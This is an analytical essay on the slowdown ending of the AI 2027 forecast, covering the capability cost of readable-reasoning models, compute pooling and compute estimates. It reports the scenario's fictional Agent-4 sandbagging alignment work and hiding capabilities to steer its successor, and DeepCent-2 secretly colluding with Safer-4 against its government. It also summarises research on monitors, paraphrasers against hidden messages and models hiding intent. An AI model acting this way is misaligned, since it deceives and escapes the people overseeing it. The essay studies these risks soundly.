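# Pooling American compute to pay for safer AI in the AI 2027 slowdown ending

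## What happens in the slowdown ending?

*AI 2027* is a forecast of AI development written as a story, told mostly month by month from mid-2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it on 3 April 2025. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy after doing AI safety research; Romeo Dean, who was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) worked forward from the present, asking at each step what would happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

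*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. The authors first wrote a "race" ending, which seemed to them the most plausible continuation, then returned to the branching point and wrote a "slowdown" ending in which humans stay in control. They call the slowdown ending a forecast, not a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they recommend delaying superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) to 2040.

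The scenario's dates are uncertain. 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AI of this kind, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They also think the events of 2027, once under way, could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

### The companies and the units

The two main companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, are fictional. OpenBrain stands for whichever American company leads the field, and AI 2027 puts the other developers three to nine months behind it. DeepCent is the leading Chinese developer. From mid-2026 the Chinese government gathers the country's best researchers around DeepCent and directs most new chips to it. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained model), and DeepCent builds on the stolen copy.

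*Compute* is the processing power of AI chips. Developers use it to train models, run them, and test research ideas by experiment. In 2027, a shortage of compute for experiments holds OpenBrain back more than a shortage for the other two uses. Compute is usually measured in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), which *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines as AI-relevant compute converted into units of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the story, the Chinese datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear plant holds 5 million H100e in August 2027 and draws 4 gigawatts.

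A developer's *compute share* is the part of the world's AI-relevant compute that it can use, whoever owns the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies as of 2026, while a large portion of Google's chips is not available to Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's separate count by owner credits rented compute to the cloud company, so a share taken from that count can be a poor measure of the compute a laboratory can use. OpenBrain's share in the story is based on the compute it uses, which it has in collaboration with a large cloud provider.

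OpenBrain's *lead* is the number of months DeepCent needs, at its own undisturbed pace, to reach OpenBrain's current level. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind and moving at about half OpenBrain's pace, so OpenBrain would cover the same distance in roughly one month.

The last term is the *research progress multiplier*, which measures how much AI help speeds up AI research. In early 2026 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, meaning it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier covers everything research requires, including the time experiments take to run, so it is far lower than the raw speed of the AIs. In March 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier is 4, even though its AI workforce is equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working thirty times faster than a person.

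The multiplier measures only progress from better algorithms, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same compute. AI 2027 estimates that these account for about half of current AI progress and that adding chips accounts for the rest. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, its total progress is therefore only about five times faster than normal.

The multiplier also measures speed relative to ordinary research. Suppose ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only until the research reached the same diminishing returns that human researchers would have reached years later. In this example, that happens after five to ten halvings, or within about five weeks at most.

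### From the vote to the deal

OpenBrain builds Agent-4 in September 2027. Around 300,000 copies of it do AI research at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 reasons by passing long lists of numbers back to itself instead of words, a method AI 2027 calls "neuralese". Neither the staff nor Agent-3, the older model assigned to monitor it, can follow its reasoning.

Then the safety team finds two warning signs. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks (work on making AIs pursue the goals their developers intend), as though Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it dwelling on deception and AI takeover when its task gives it no reason to. The evidence is not conclusive, but the team proposes suspending Agent-4 and having Agent-3 design a successor that is transparent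 and trustworthy, even if less capable.

**October 2027.** A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid the public backlash the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to manage OpenBrain jointly. The researchers who want to go on argue that DeepCent is just two months behind, so that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down anyway. (In the race ending it votes 6–4 the other way, and Agent-4 goes on to build a successor that serves Agent-4.)

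OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been coordinating, which forces them to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before. They take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had largely learned how to read the inner workings of AI models and had been hiding this so that it could shape the next model to serve its own goals. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models.

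The replacement, Safer-1, has to think in English, and OpenBrain does not train those thoughts to look nice, since that could teach the model to disguise them. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same things as Agent-4's did. But people can read its thoughts, so they would quickly notice any substantial plotting.

Safer-1's readable design makes it much less capable than Agent-4. Agent-4 had a research multiplier of 70 by this point, so a week of research with it was worth about sixteen months of unaided work. Safer-1 barely reaches 20, which makes a week with it worth less than five months.

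In the main text, Agent-4 is shut down before Safer-1 arrives, but in Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because unassisted humans could hardly keep up any more. The two accounts are consistent if the shutdown comes late in the month. Agent-4's help is part of the reason Safer-1 arrives so quickly.

By November 2027, OpenBrain has spent a month training a model weaker than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is rushing ahead. The President negotiates with the other American AI companies, whose leaders agree to a soft form of nationalisation in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project. He then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the five leading rivals' advanced AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises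 OpenBrain's share of compute from 20 to 50 percent. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and as many government officials, including the President.

By December 2027, OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. The two now run AIs of similar capability, and cyberattacks between them have reached a deadlock, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute. The Chinese leadership fears that this advantage will turn into a lead it can never close. It wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but the two governments reach no agreement.

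By January 2028, hundreds more alignment researchers have joined OpenBrain. They spend the month trying different training methods on Safer-1 and reading its thoughts to see what goals it has learned. The result is Safer-2, whose thoughts are still readable and which, unlike Safer-1, is aligned. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October, so OpenBrain has taken about three months to regain that level.

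DeepCent's staff suspect that their model, DeepCent-1, has the same hidden flaw as Agent-4. They cannot slow down without falling behind, and the Chinese leadership settles for a quick alignment method that everyone in the room thinks will probably work.

In February 2028, OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again, which AI 2027 attributes to its compute. Safer-3 beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and has a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent-1. Safer-3 uses a more advanced design, closer to Agent-4's, and people can no longer read its thoughts directly, so they rely on Safer-2 to do so. American cyberattacks, together with the precautions they force on DeepCent, now slow Chinese progress by 40 percent. The President chooses to race after Safer-3 lays out three options: holding back, racing, or making a deal with China.

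In April 2028, Safer-4 is superintelligent. Almost half a million copies do research at forty times human speed, and the human researchers can't keep up. The case for trusting Safer-4 seems to hold, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests behind it. Some of the alignment team beg for more time. OpenBrain has half the world's compute, but DeepCent is too close behind for it to wait, so it goes ahead with the most dangerous step in the story.

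The arms build-up continues through the spring of 2028, and a summit in June fails. In July, DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2, secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it is misaligned and offers to betray the Chinese government. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space, and Safer-4 gets the larger share because its side is stronger. For the public, they draft a peace treaty to be enforced by a jointly designed AI running on new chips in both countries. Safer-4 reports the whole deal to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both governments sign the treaty, which ends the race.

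### The figures side by side

The table lists Kokotajlo and colleagues' numbers for these months, starting with August 2027, the last pre-vote month for which they give both sides' multipliers. A dash means they give no figure or position for that month.

| Month | OpenBrain's leading model | Multiplier | OpenBrain's compute share | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25x | 20% | two months behind, 10x |
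| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x | 20% | two months behind |
| October 2027, before the shutdown | Agent-4 | 70x | 20% | two months behind |
| October 2027, after the shutdown | Safer-1 | 20x | 20% | catching up |
| November 2027 | Safer-1 | – | 50% | catching up |
| December 2027 | Safer-1 | – | 50% | level |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about that of Agent-4 in October | – | – |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200x | – | close behind, 150x |
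| April 2028 | Safer-4 | – | – | close behind |
| July 2028 | Safer-4 | – | – | the weaker side in the deal |

DeepCent's share is 10 percent in August 2027, and OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in December implies that it is still 10 percent then. All American companies together hold about 70 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain can absorb only enough of this to reach 50 percent, because the rest is in small clusters, serves critical purposes or would be too hard to secure.

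Kokotajlo and Lifland call the February multipliers highly uncertain estimates. They explain that a multiplier above about 25x represents an AI whose judgement about which experiments to run is well beyond that of the best human researchers. Nobody has observed such an AI, so there is no record to check the numbers against. OpenBrain's entire measured advantage in February is the difference between 200x and 150x, which could easily be smaller than the error in either figure.

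The order of events is easier to reason about than the exact values. OpenBrain starts with a two-month lead and takes about three months to rebuild the capabilities it gave up for a safer model, while DeepCent keeps advancing. The lead is therefore too short to cover the rebuilding. A leader that chooses a weaker model needs another advantage to stay ahead, and OpenBrain gets most of that advantage from its American competitors' chips.

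## How much capability do the Safer models give up?

Researchers use the terms *alignment tax* and *safety tax* for the capability a developer loses by choosing a safer design. OpenBrain loses capability when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, and the more it loses, the more it needs its rivals' chips.

### The loss in three units

Switching to the Safer models cuts OpenBrain's research speed multiplier from 70x to 20x, a factor of 3.5. Counting the progress that comes from added chips hardly changes this ratio. If chips supply half of normal progress and that half continues at its normal pace, OpenBrain's total progress drops from about 35 times normal to about 10 times. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10x in June 2027 and 25x in August, so the switch returns the company to roughly its July speed.

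OpenBrain needs about three months, from October 2027 to January 2028, to get back to Agent-4's level. As a rough check, research multipliers of 25x through August and 50x through September mean OpenBrain did about 75 months' worth of ordinary research going from roughly Safer-1's level to Agent-4's. Repeating that at a steady 20x would take nearly four months. Three months is still reasonable because OpenBrain can reuse much of what it learned the first time, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Safer-1 to improve with more training and design changes.

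OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 in the race ending and four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. In the slowdown ending it has had half the world's compute since November 2027, and without the extra chips the delay would presumably have been longer.

The third unit is months of ordinary research, meaning algorithmic work without AI assistance. One month at 70x equals 70 of these months, or almost six years, and one month at 20x equals 20. By this arithmetic, OpenBrain lost twelve and a half years of research by using Safer-1 instead of Agent-4 for three months.

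Diminishing returns make the real loss smaller. Suppose five years of ordinary research would exhaust everything that can be done with the current kind of model. Agent-4 would do that research in 26 days and Safer-1 in three months. Both would reach the same limit, so OpenBrain would lose about two months rather than twelve years. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is already close to such a limit in September, when it makes a year's progress every week.

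The example leaves out two ways the loss could be bigger. A faster researcher gets to the next kind of model sooner and can start on new improvements, as Agent-4 does in the race ending when it designs Agent-5. And a model that has to think in English may have a lower maximum capability than one that doesn't, in which case extra time would never close the gap.

### One-off and running costs

Part of the penalty is a one-time setback. OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and removes the vector-based reasoning and memory that arrived with Agent-3. Agent-4 began as a copy of Agent-3, so OpenBrain discards most of a year's training. Agent-2 gave a multiplier of only 3 in January 2027.

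More chips help directly with this kind of loss. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a model of Agent-4's design takes about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's chips, and a bigger cluster could shorten that. More chips also help OpenBrain search for Safer-2's training method, since it can try more methods at once.

One of the scenario's suggestions for Safer-2 is to spend 40 percent of the compute budget on alignment training instead of 1 percent, as quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*. After pooling, OpenBrain could set aside 40 percent of its compute for this and still have 30 percent of the world's compute for other work, compared with just under 20 percent before pooling.

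Safer-1 needs extra compute for every task, mainly because it has to reason in English. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 16.6 bits of information. The vectors that Agent-4 passes back to itself contain thousands of numbers and could carry over 1,000 times more information. Safer-1 may therefore need many written steps for something Agent-4 does in one. Extra chips let OpenBrain run more copies of Safer-1, but they do less to speed up a single line of reasoning, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

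English does have one advantage, which is that a model reasoning in text can learn from all the words of a training sentence at once, while a model reasoning in vectors has to go through them one at a time. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed in 2025 that this was why the leading companies had not yet adopted vector-based reasoning in their best models. OpenBrain gets some training compute back by giving up vector-based reasoning.

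OpenBrain also adds *paraphrasers*, which reword Safer-1's reasoning so that it can't easily hide messages in its choice of words. For large tasks, one copy of Safer-1 makes the plan, another explains it and another carries it out. More chips can supply the compute for the extra text these measures generate, and for automated monitoring. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that a monitor that takes a tenth as much compute to run as Agent-4 could check a tenth of Agent-4's work using 1 percent of total compute. By the same arithmetic, checking all of it would take 10 percent.

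OpenBrain seems to have enough compute for these safety measures, because it uses little of it to run AI researchers. In June 2027 it uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent for experiments. If the safety measures tripled the compute needed to run the copies, they would take up another 12 percent of the total, which is far too little to explain a 3.5-fold loss of research speed.

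Most of the loss is probably in research quality. Agent-4 is far above Kokotajlo and Lifland's threshold of about 25x for better-than-human research judgement, and Safer-1 is just below it. More chips let Safer-1 run more experiments, including ones a better researcher would have skipped, but can't improve its judgement. How much the extra experiments help depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute.

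More chips help least with the time people spend reading. In April 2027, OpenBrain's staff already need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day. The Safer models are designed so that people can follow their reasoning, which takes time. If a round of research takes eight days of machine time and two days of reading, 2.5 times the compute could shorten it from ten days to a little over five. If it takes two days of machine time and eight of reading, the same increase would shorten it only to about nine.

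OpenBrain can bring in more people to read the models' thoughts, and hundreds of alignment researchers do join. It can also have a trusted AI do the reading, as when Safer-2 reads Safer-3's thoughts. Using an AI removes the delay, but also much of the human checking for which OpenBrain accepted the penalty.

### What readable reasoning costs in real systems

No real developer has replaced a model like Agent-4 with one like Safer-1, so nobody has directly measured how much capability is lost. The closest evidence is about *chain of thought*, the text today's reasoning models write to work through a problem before they answer.

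OpenAI has used the term *monitorability tax* for two different drawbacks of keeping that text useful to people checking it. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, the tax is a gain that developers give up. The researchers let a monitor read a model's thoughts during training and rewarded the model when the monitor approved. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Developers may therefore have to avoid basing rewards on the model's thoughts and give up the gain, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1.

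OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes the monitorability tax as the capability a developer loses by using a model that is easier to monitor. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor, in this case another AI, can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. In one test, the model gets a coding task that has no honest solution. If its code passes the checks, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to find the evidence.

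The basic score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it never clears an innocent case. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of this kind, with 24 test environments in total.

To study this trade-off, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that spanned a hundredfold range. It then gave them all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort (the length of its reasoning before it answers) and compared monitorability between models with equal average scores on three standard tests: GPQA-Diamond (science), AIME 2025 (maths) and CodeForces (programming).

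A smaller model that thought for longer could match a larger one that thought briefly, and monitors found the smaller model easier to read. The larger model may be harder to read because it does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can go unwritten. The smaller model's longer reasoning used more inference compute, the compute needed to run a model. The larger model would have scored a little better if OpenAI had used that extra compute to let it think longer, and this difference in score is the tax. OpenAI described it in its announcement as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability" and didn't give a percentage.

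Other results suggest that, for now, models can keep their reasoning readable without giving up much capability. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability. Asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered made it easier to monitor, and this uses extra compute only when someone wants a closer look. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used an AI to grade chains of thought on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both, but the grading measures how readable models are by default and doesn't test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

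Developers may also be able to restore readability after losing it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that recovered much of the monitorability of deliberately degraded models and improved it in ordinary ones. OpenAI has added scores from its evaluations to its published system cards for models up to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores measure how well monitors can read the models, but not how much capability is given up to keep them readable.

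This evidence can't confirm or rule out a 3.5-fold loss of research speed. All the models in OpenAI's comparison reason in text, so the comparison doesn't show how much capability a model would lose by moving from vectors to English. It is better evidence of what OpenBrain would gain. Guan and colleagues estimate how well people could monitor a model that reasons in vectors by monitoring only actions and final answers, which works much less well than reading the chain of thought.

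Test scores are also a poor guide to research speed. If a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would finish about 13 percent of such projects, while one at 97 percent would finish about 5 percent. A one-point difference in test scores could become a nearly threefold difference in finished work. Real researchers catch many of their mistakes, so the true effect would be smaller. Where experiments are the bottleneck, a slower model might hardly delay the research.

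OpenAI's study also left out how long the models took to answer, and time is what a research multiplier measures. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that readable reasoning lowers scores only slightly on today's maths, science and coding tests.

### How wrong could the story's figure be?

The Safer models could give up almost no capability. They give up a lot in the story because OpenBrain's best model no longer thinks in English by the time anyone needs to check it. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in English that mostly reflects their real reasoning. People would then notice misalignment much sooner, and OpenBrain would not have to go back to an older design. It would still have to spend resources on monitoring and on training with better goals.

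Many people in the industry seem to expect something like this. Kokotajlo and Lifland say, based on personal conversations, that most people they know at the leading AI companies don't think they will need to slow down at all. These people could be wrong, as DeepCent is in the story.

The penalty could also be far larger than 3.5-fold. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, which uses data up to October 2025, argues that AIs that reason in English may never become superhuman coders. It measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The post assumes that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 800 hours at 50% reliability. It estimates that training a model to reason can multiply its horizon by at most 20, so the model would need a horizon of 40 hours before that training. Extending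 past trends, the post concludes that reaching 40 hours would take about 5,000 trillion tokens of training text, far more than developers could find.

If that is right, Safer-1 could not exist as described. The first superhuman coder gives OpenBrain a multiplier of only 4 in March 2027, so an English-reasoning model would stay below 4, a drop of more than seventeenfold from 70x. It would need more than fifteen months, instead of three, to do five years' worth of ordinary research. OpenBrain would have to invent a new design that was both readable and powerful.

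Later results have weakened the argument. The post relied partly on an apparent slowdown in 2025, when GPT-5 had the longest time horizon, at two hours and 17 minutes. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If that model still reasons in text, AI has advanced further while reasoning in English than the 2025 trend suggested, though 16 hours is far below 800 hours.

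Whatever the multiplier, the three-month figure depends on OpenBrain quickly finding a training method that produces an aligned model. It finds one within about two months of Safer-1's appearance, and *AI 2027* concedes that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. If the search took a year, the penalty would be at least a year, even if Safer-1 were as fast as Agent-4. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios in July 2026 that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". He was describing a deliberate slowdown under an international deal, in which no developer would have to make up the lost time with a rival's chips.

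## Where does OpenBrain's extra compute come from?

OpenBrain goes from 20 to 50 percent of the world's compute by taking over chips that other American companies were using. Dean's compute forecast is detailed enough to check whether those companies would have that much. Dean expects a world stock of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027, so OpenBrain would need 30 million H100e from them.

### Owners and users

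Dean divides this stock by who owns the chips and, separately, by who uses them. Microsoft, Google and Amazon own 18 percent each, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) own 9 percent each, and smaller American companies own another 9 percent. The leading AI developer owns 6 percent but uses 20 percent, because it rents the rest from cloud companies. Anthropic isn't among the owners but uses 11 percent.

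Besides the leader's 20 percent and Anthropic's 11, Dean expects Google's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to use 16 percent, xAI 12, Meta's AGI work 6 and China's 12. The four American developers behind the leader therefore use 45 percent, and in the story two thirds of that goes to the leader. The share may be a little higher, because Dean has xAI using three points more than it owns and doesn't explain the difference. If xAI used only the 9 percent it owns, the share would be 71 percent.

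AI 2027 counts compute by who uses it, but who owns it still affects how a transfer would work. The chips Anthropic uses are mainly in datacentres owned by Amazon and Google. Closing Anthropic's project would free those chips, but OpenBrain would get them only if Amazon and Google chose, or were ordered, to rent them to OpenBrain.

The 70 percent that Kokotajlo and Lifland give the United States is closer to the figures for compute use than to Dean's figures for ownership, which give American companies 87 percent. The five American developers use 65 percent, and other American users bring the total to 76, not counting Google's and Meta's ordinary products. The 70 percent also fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's note on early 2027, in which OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's. The American total is then seven times DeepCent's,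 or 70 percent of the world's compute if DeepCent has a tenth.

The 50 percent cap on the pool is a judgement supported by reasons but not by a calculation. It would give OpenBrain about 77 percent of all the compute the five developers use.

### From twofold to fivefold

By August 2027, DeepCent has 60 percent of China's compute in its main datacentre zone and uses another 15 percent elsewhere for less important work. Dean puts China's share of world compute at 12 to 13 percent, which gives DeepCent 9 to 10 percent of the world total. OpenBrain therefore has a little over twice DeepCent's compute before pooling and a little over five times as much afterwards.

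Counting chips gives nearly the same answer. DeepCent's main zone holds 5 million H100e. If that is 60 percent of the national total, China has 8.3 million and DeepCent uses about 6.3 million. Dean puts the leading developer's average use in the third quarter of 2027 at 12 million, 1.9 times DeepCent's.

Both ratios shrink under other assumptions in the same forecast. Dean forecasts that China will devote 90 percent of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027, which would give DeepCent 12 percent of the world's compute and cut OpenBrain's advantage to 1.7x before pooling and 4.2x after. Dean also gives a range of 15 to 20 percent for the two or three largest companies. If OpenBrain had 15 percent and DeepCent had 12 percent, OpenBrain's advantage would be 1.25x before pooling and 3.75x after.

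### What OpenBrain does with its chips

Dean breaks down the leading developer's compute in the last quarter of 2027, assuming it is racing:

| Use | Share of the leader's compute |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Synthetic data (training material written by AIs) | 22% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 13% |
| Running AI researchers | 6% |
| Monitoring | 4% |

Dean estimates that in 2024 experiments took only 4 percent of the compute, while training took 40 percent and serving customers took 33 percent. The share for experiments grows because AI researchers become plentiful while the compute to test their ideas remains scarce. Dean keeps the share for running those researchers at 6 percent because running more of them would use up chips needed for their experiments.

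If OpenBrain kept these proportions after pooling, its compute for experiments would rise from 7 million to 17.5 million H100e by the end of the year, and its compute for running AI researchers would rise from 1.2 million to 3 million. Most of the benefit to research would therefore have to come from more or larger experiments.

Pooling would also shorten training, probably by more than the scenario implies. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that training a model of Agent-4's design would take three weeks, but they assume 4 × 10²⁸ operations and give OpenBrain 100 million H100e, which is Dean's figure for the entire world. With the 15 million H100e that Dean estimates the leader would use in that quarter, training would take about 77 days even if OpenBrain used every chip. With 50 million, it would take 23 days.

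OpenBrain's rivals are already using their chips before OpenBrain gets them. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the rivals did the same, only about 22 of their 45 points would go to research, and pooling 30 would mean taking chips away from paying customers. If they had all shifted towards research as far as Dean expects the leader to, about 39 points would be available without taking any from customers.

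### Why thirty points are worth less than thirty

H100e ratings reflect only a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI cautions that chips with the same rating can differ in usefulness because of their memory and software, and that the conversion works best for training. A developer that has written its software for one kind of chip can't immediately make full use of another.

OpenBrain would run into this problem quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI used almost entirely Nvidia chips in 2025. About three quarters of Google's compute came from its own TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium chips probably drew about half the power in Anthropic's fleet. Meta and xAI relied mostly on Nvidia, but Dean gives them only 18 points combined in 2027. So if OpenBrain runs on Nvidia chips and the mix of chips hasn't changed much, at least 12 of its 30 new points have to come from Google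 and Anthropic.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the same difficulty at DeepCent, whose mixed chips are hard to connect and whose training code is slower and fails more often. In their account, the stolen Agent-2 fixes most of this within a month or two, since the work mainly takes effort and testing. Safer-1 is far more capable than Agent-2, so OpenBrain could presumably do at least as well.

A large training run needs fast connections between all its chips, but separate experiments, synthetic data generation and copies of an AI can run at different sites. OpenBrain could keep its training runs on its own campuses, which have dedicated fibre links, and send much of the rest of its work to its rivals' datacentres.

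Security makes pooling compute harder. In the story, Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain protects them by closing many of its datacentres' fast internet connections, so that a thief would need more than three months to copy them out. Sites that train together have to keep their fast links, with extra encryption and monitoring. Any rival's datacentre that ran OpenBrain's best model would need a copy of the weights and the same protection. Until it had that protection, it could do only less sensitive work.

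The scenario's figures don't include a discount for this. If the new chips were 70 percent as useful as OpenBrain's own, the 30 points would count as 21, and OpenBrain would have 4.2 to 4.6 times DeepCent's compute. That assumes DeepCent gets full value from its mixture of chips, which favors DeepCent.

### How much American developers really use

The most recent estimates of compute use are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI bases OpenAI's figure on the 1.9 gigawatts of datacentre power that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives nearly the same result. Anthropic's figure is less certain because it starts from an estimate in an OpenAI memo to investors. The figures for Google and Meta depend on guesses about how they divide their chips between AI development and other work. Google DeepMind could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e.

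Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e of chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running if installation takes three months. Dean had forecast 18 million. The last column below divides each estimate by 16 million to give its share of the world total.

| Developer | Dean's share for end of 2027 | Epoch AI's estimate for end of 2025 | Share at end of 2025 |
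|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Dean's example of a leader) | 20% | 1.74 million H100e | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 11% | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI division | 6% | 1.00 million | 6% |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 12% | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 65% | 6.13 million | 38% |

If installation took six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100e would have been running, and the five would have used 51 percent of that compute. Either way, compute was much less concentrated in 2025 than Dean expects for 2027.

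The gap could close in time. Epoch AI illustrates future growth with a scenario in which the top developers' compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. At those rates, OpenAI would have 19 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027 and Anthropic 13 percent, both close to Dean's forecast. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, though Epoch AI warns that this is too little evidence for a stable trend.

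Ownership of compute is already concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government that could direct these five companies would have access to more chips than one that could direct only the AI developers. But the companies use many of their chips for purposes other than developing their own AI. Google said that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and Google and Meta both use large amounts to choose which ads and posts people see.

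American developers have also begun renting compute from each other under ordinary contracts. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 datacentre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e, or nearly 2 percent of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Google has agreed to rent another 110,000 SpaceX chips starting in October 2026. These deals show that a developer can take over the use of a large datacentre without buying it. As a share of the world's compute, the transfer in *AI 2027* is about seventeen times as large as Colossus 1, and OpenBrain completes it in about a month.

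### China's share

The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia first designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese buyers. After the US government tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, which it sold until April 2025. China has made up part of the shortfall by smuggling chips, making its own and renting chips in other countries.

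ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all four sources:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion article by ChinaTalk also estimated about 2.8 million, based on the work Chinese companies need to do rather than the chips they have. That is 14 percent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, close to the 13 percent Dean forecasts for 2027. Excluding chips rented abroad, the share is about 9 percent.

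Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The figure is uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this mismatch as consistent with large-scale smuggling.

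Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese-built compute in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia on paper as China's main source of AI compute, although its chips may not perform as well as their ratings suggest. Its output is still small by world standards. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Huawei shipped 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Huawei's share of the total works out to about 3 percent.

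Legal chip imports to China have only just restarted, with Nvidia shipping the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, under a new American licence. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reported in August that these sales were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly datacentre revenue, and that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included none.

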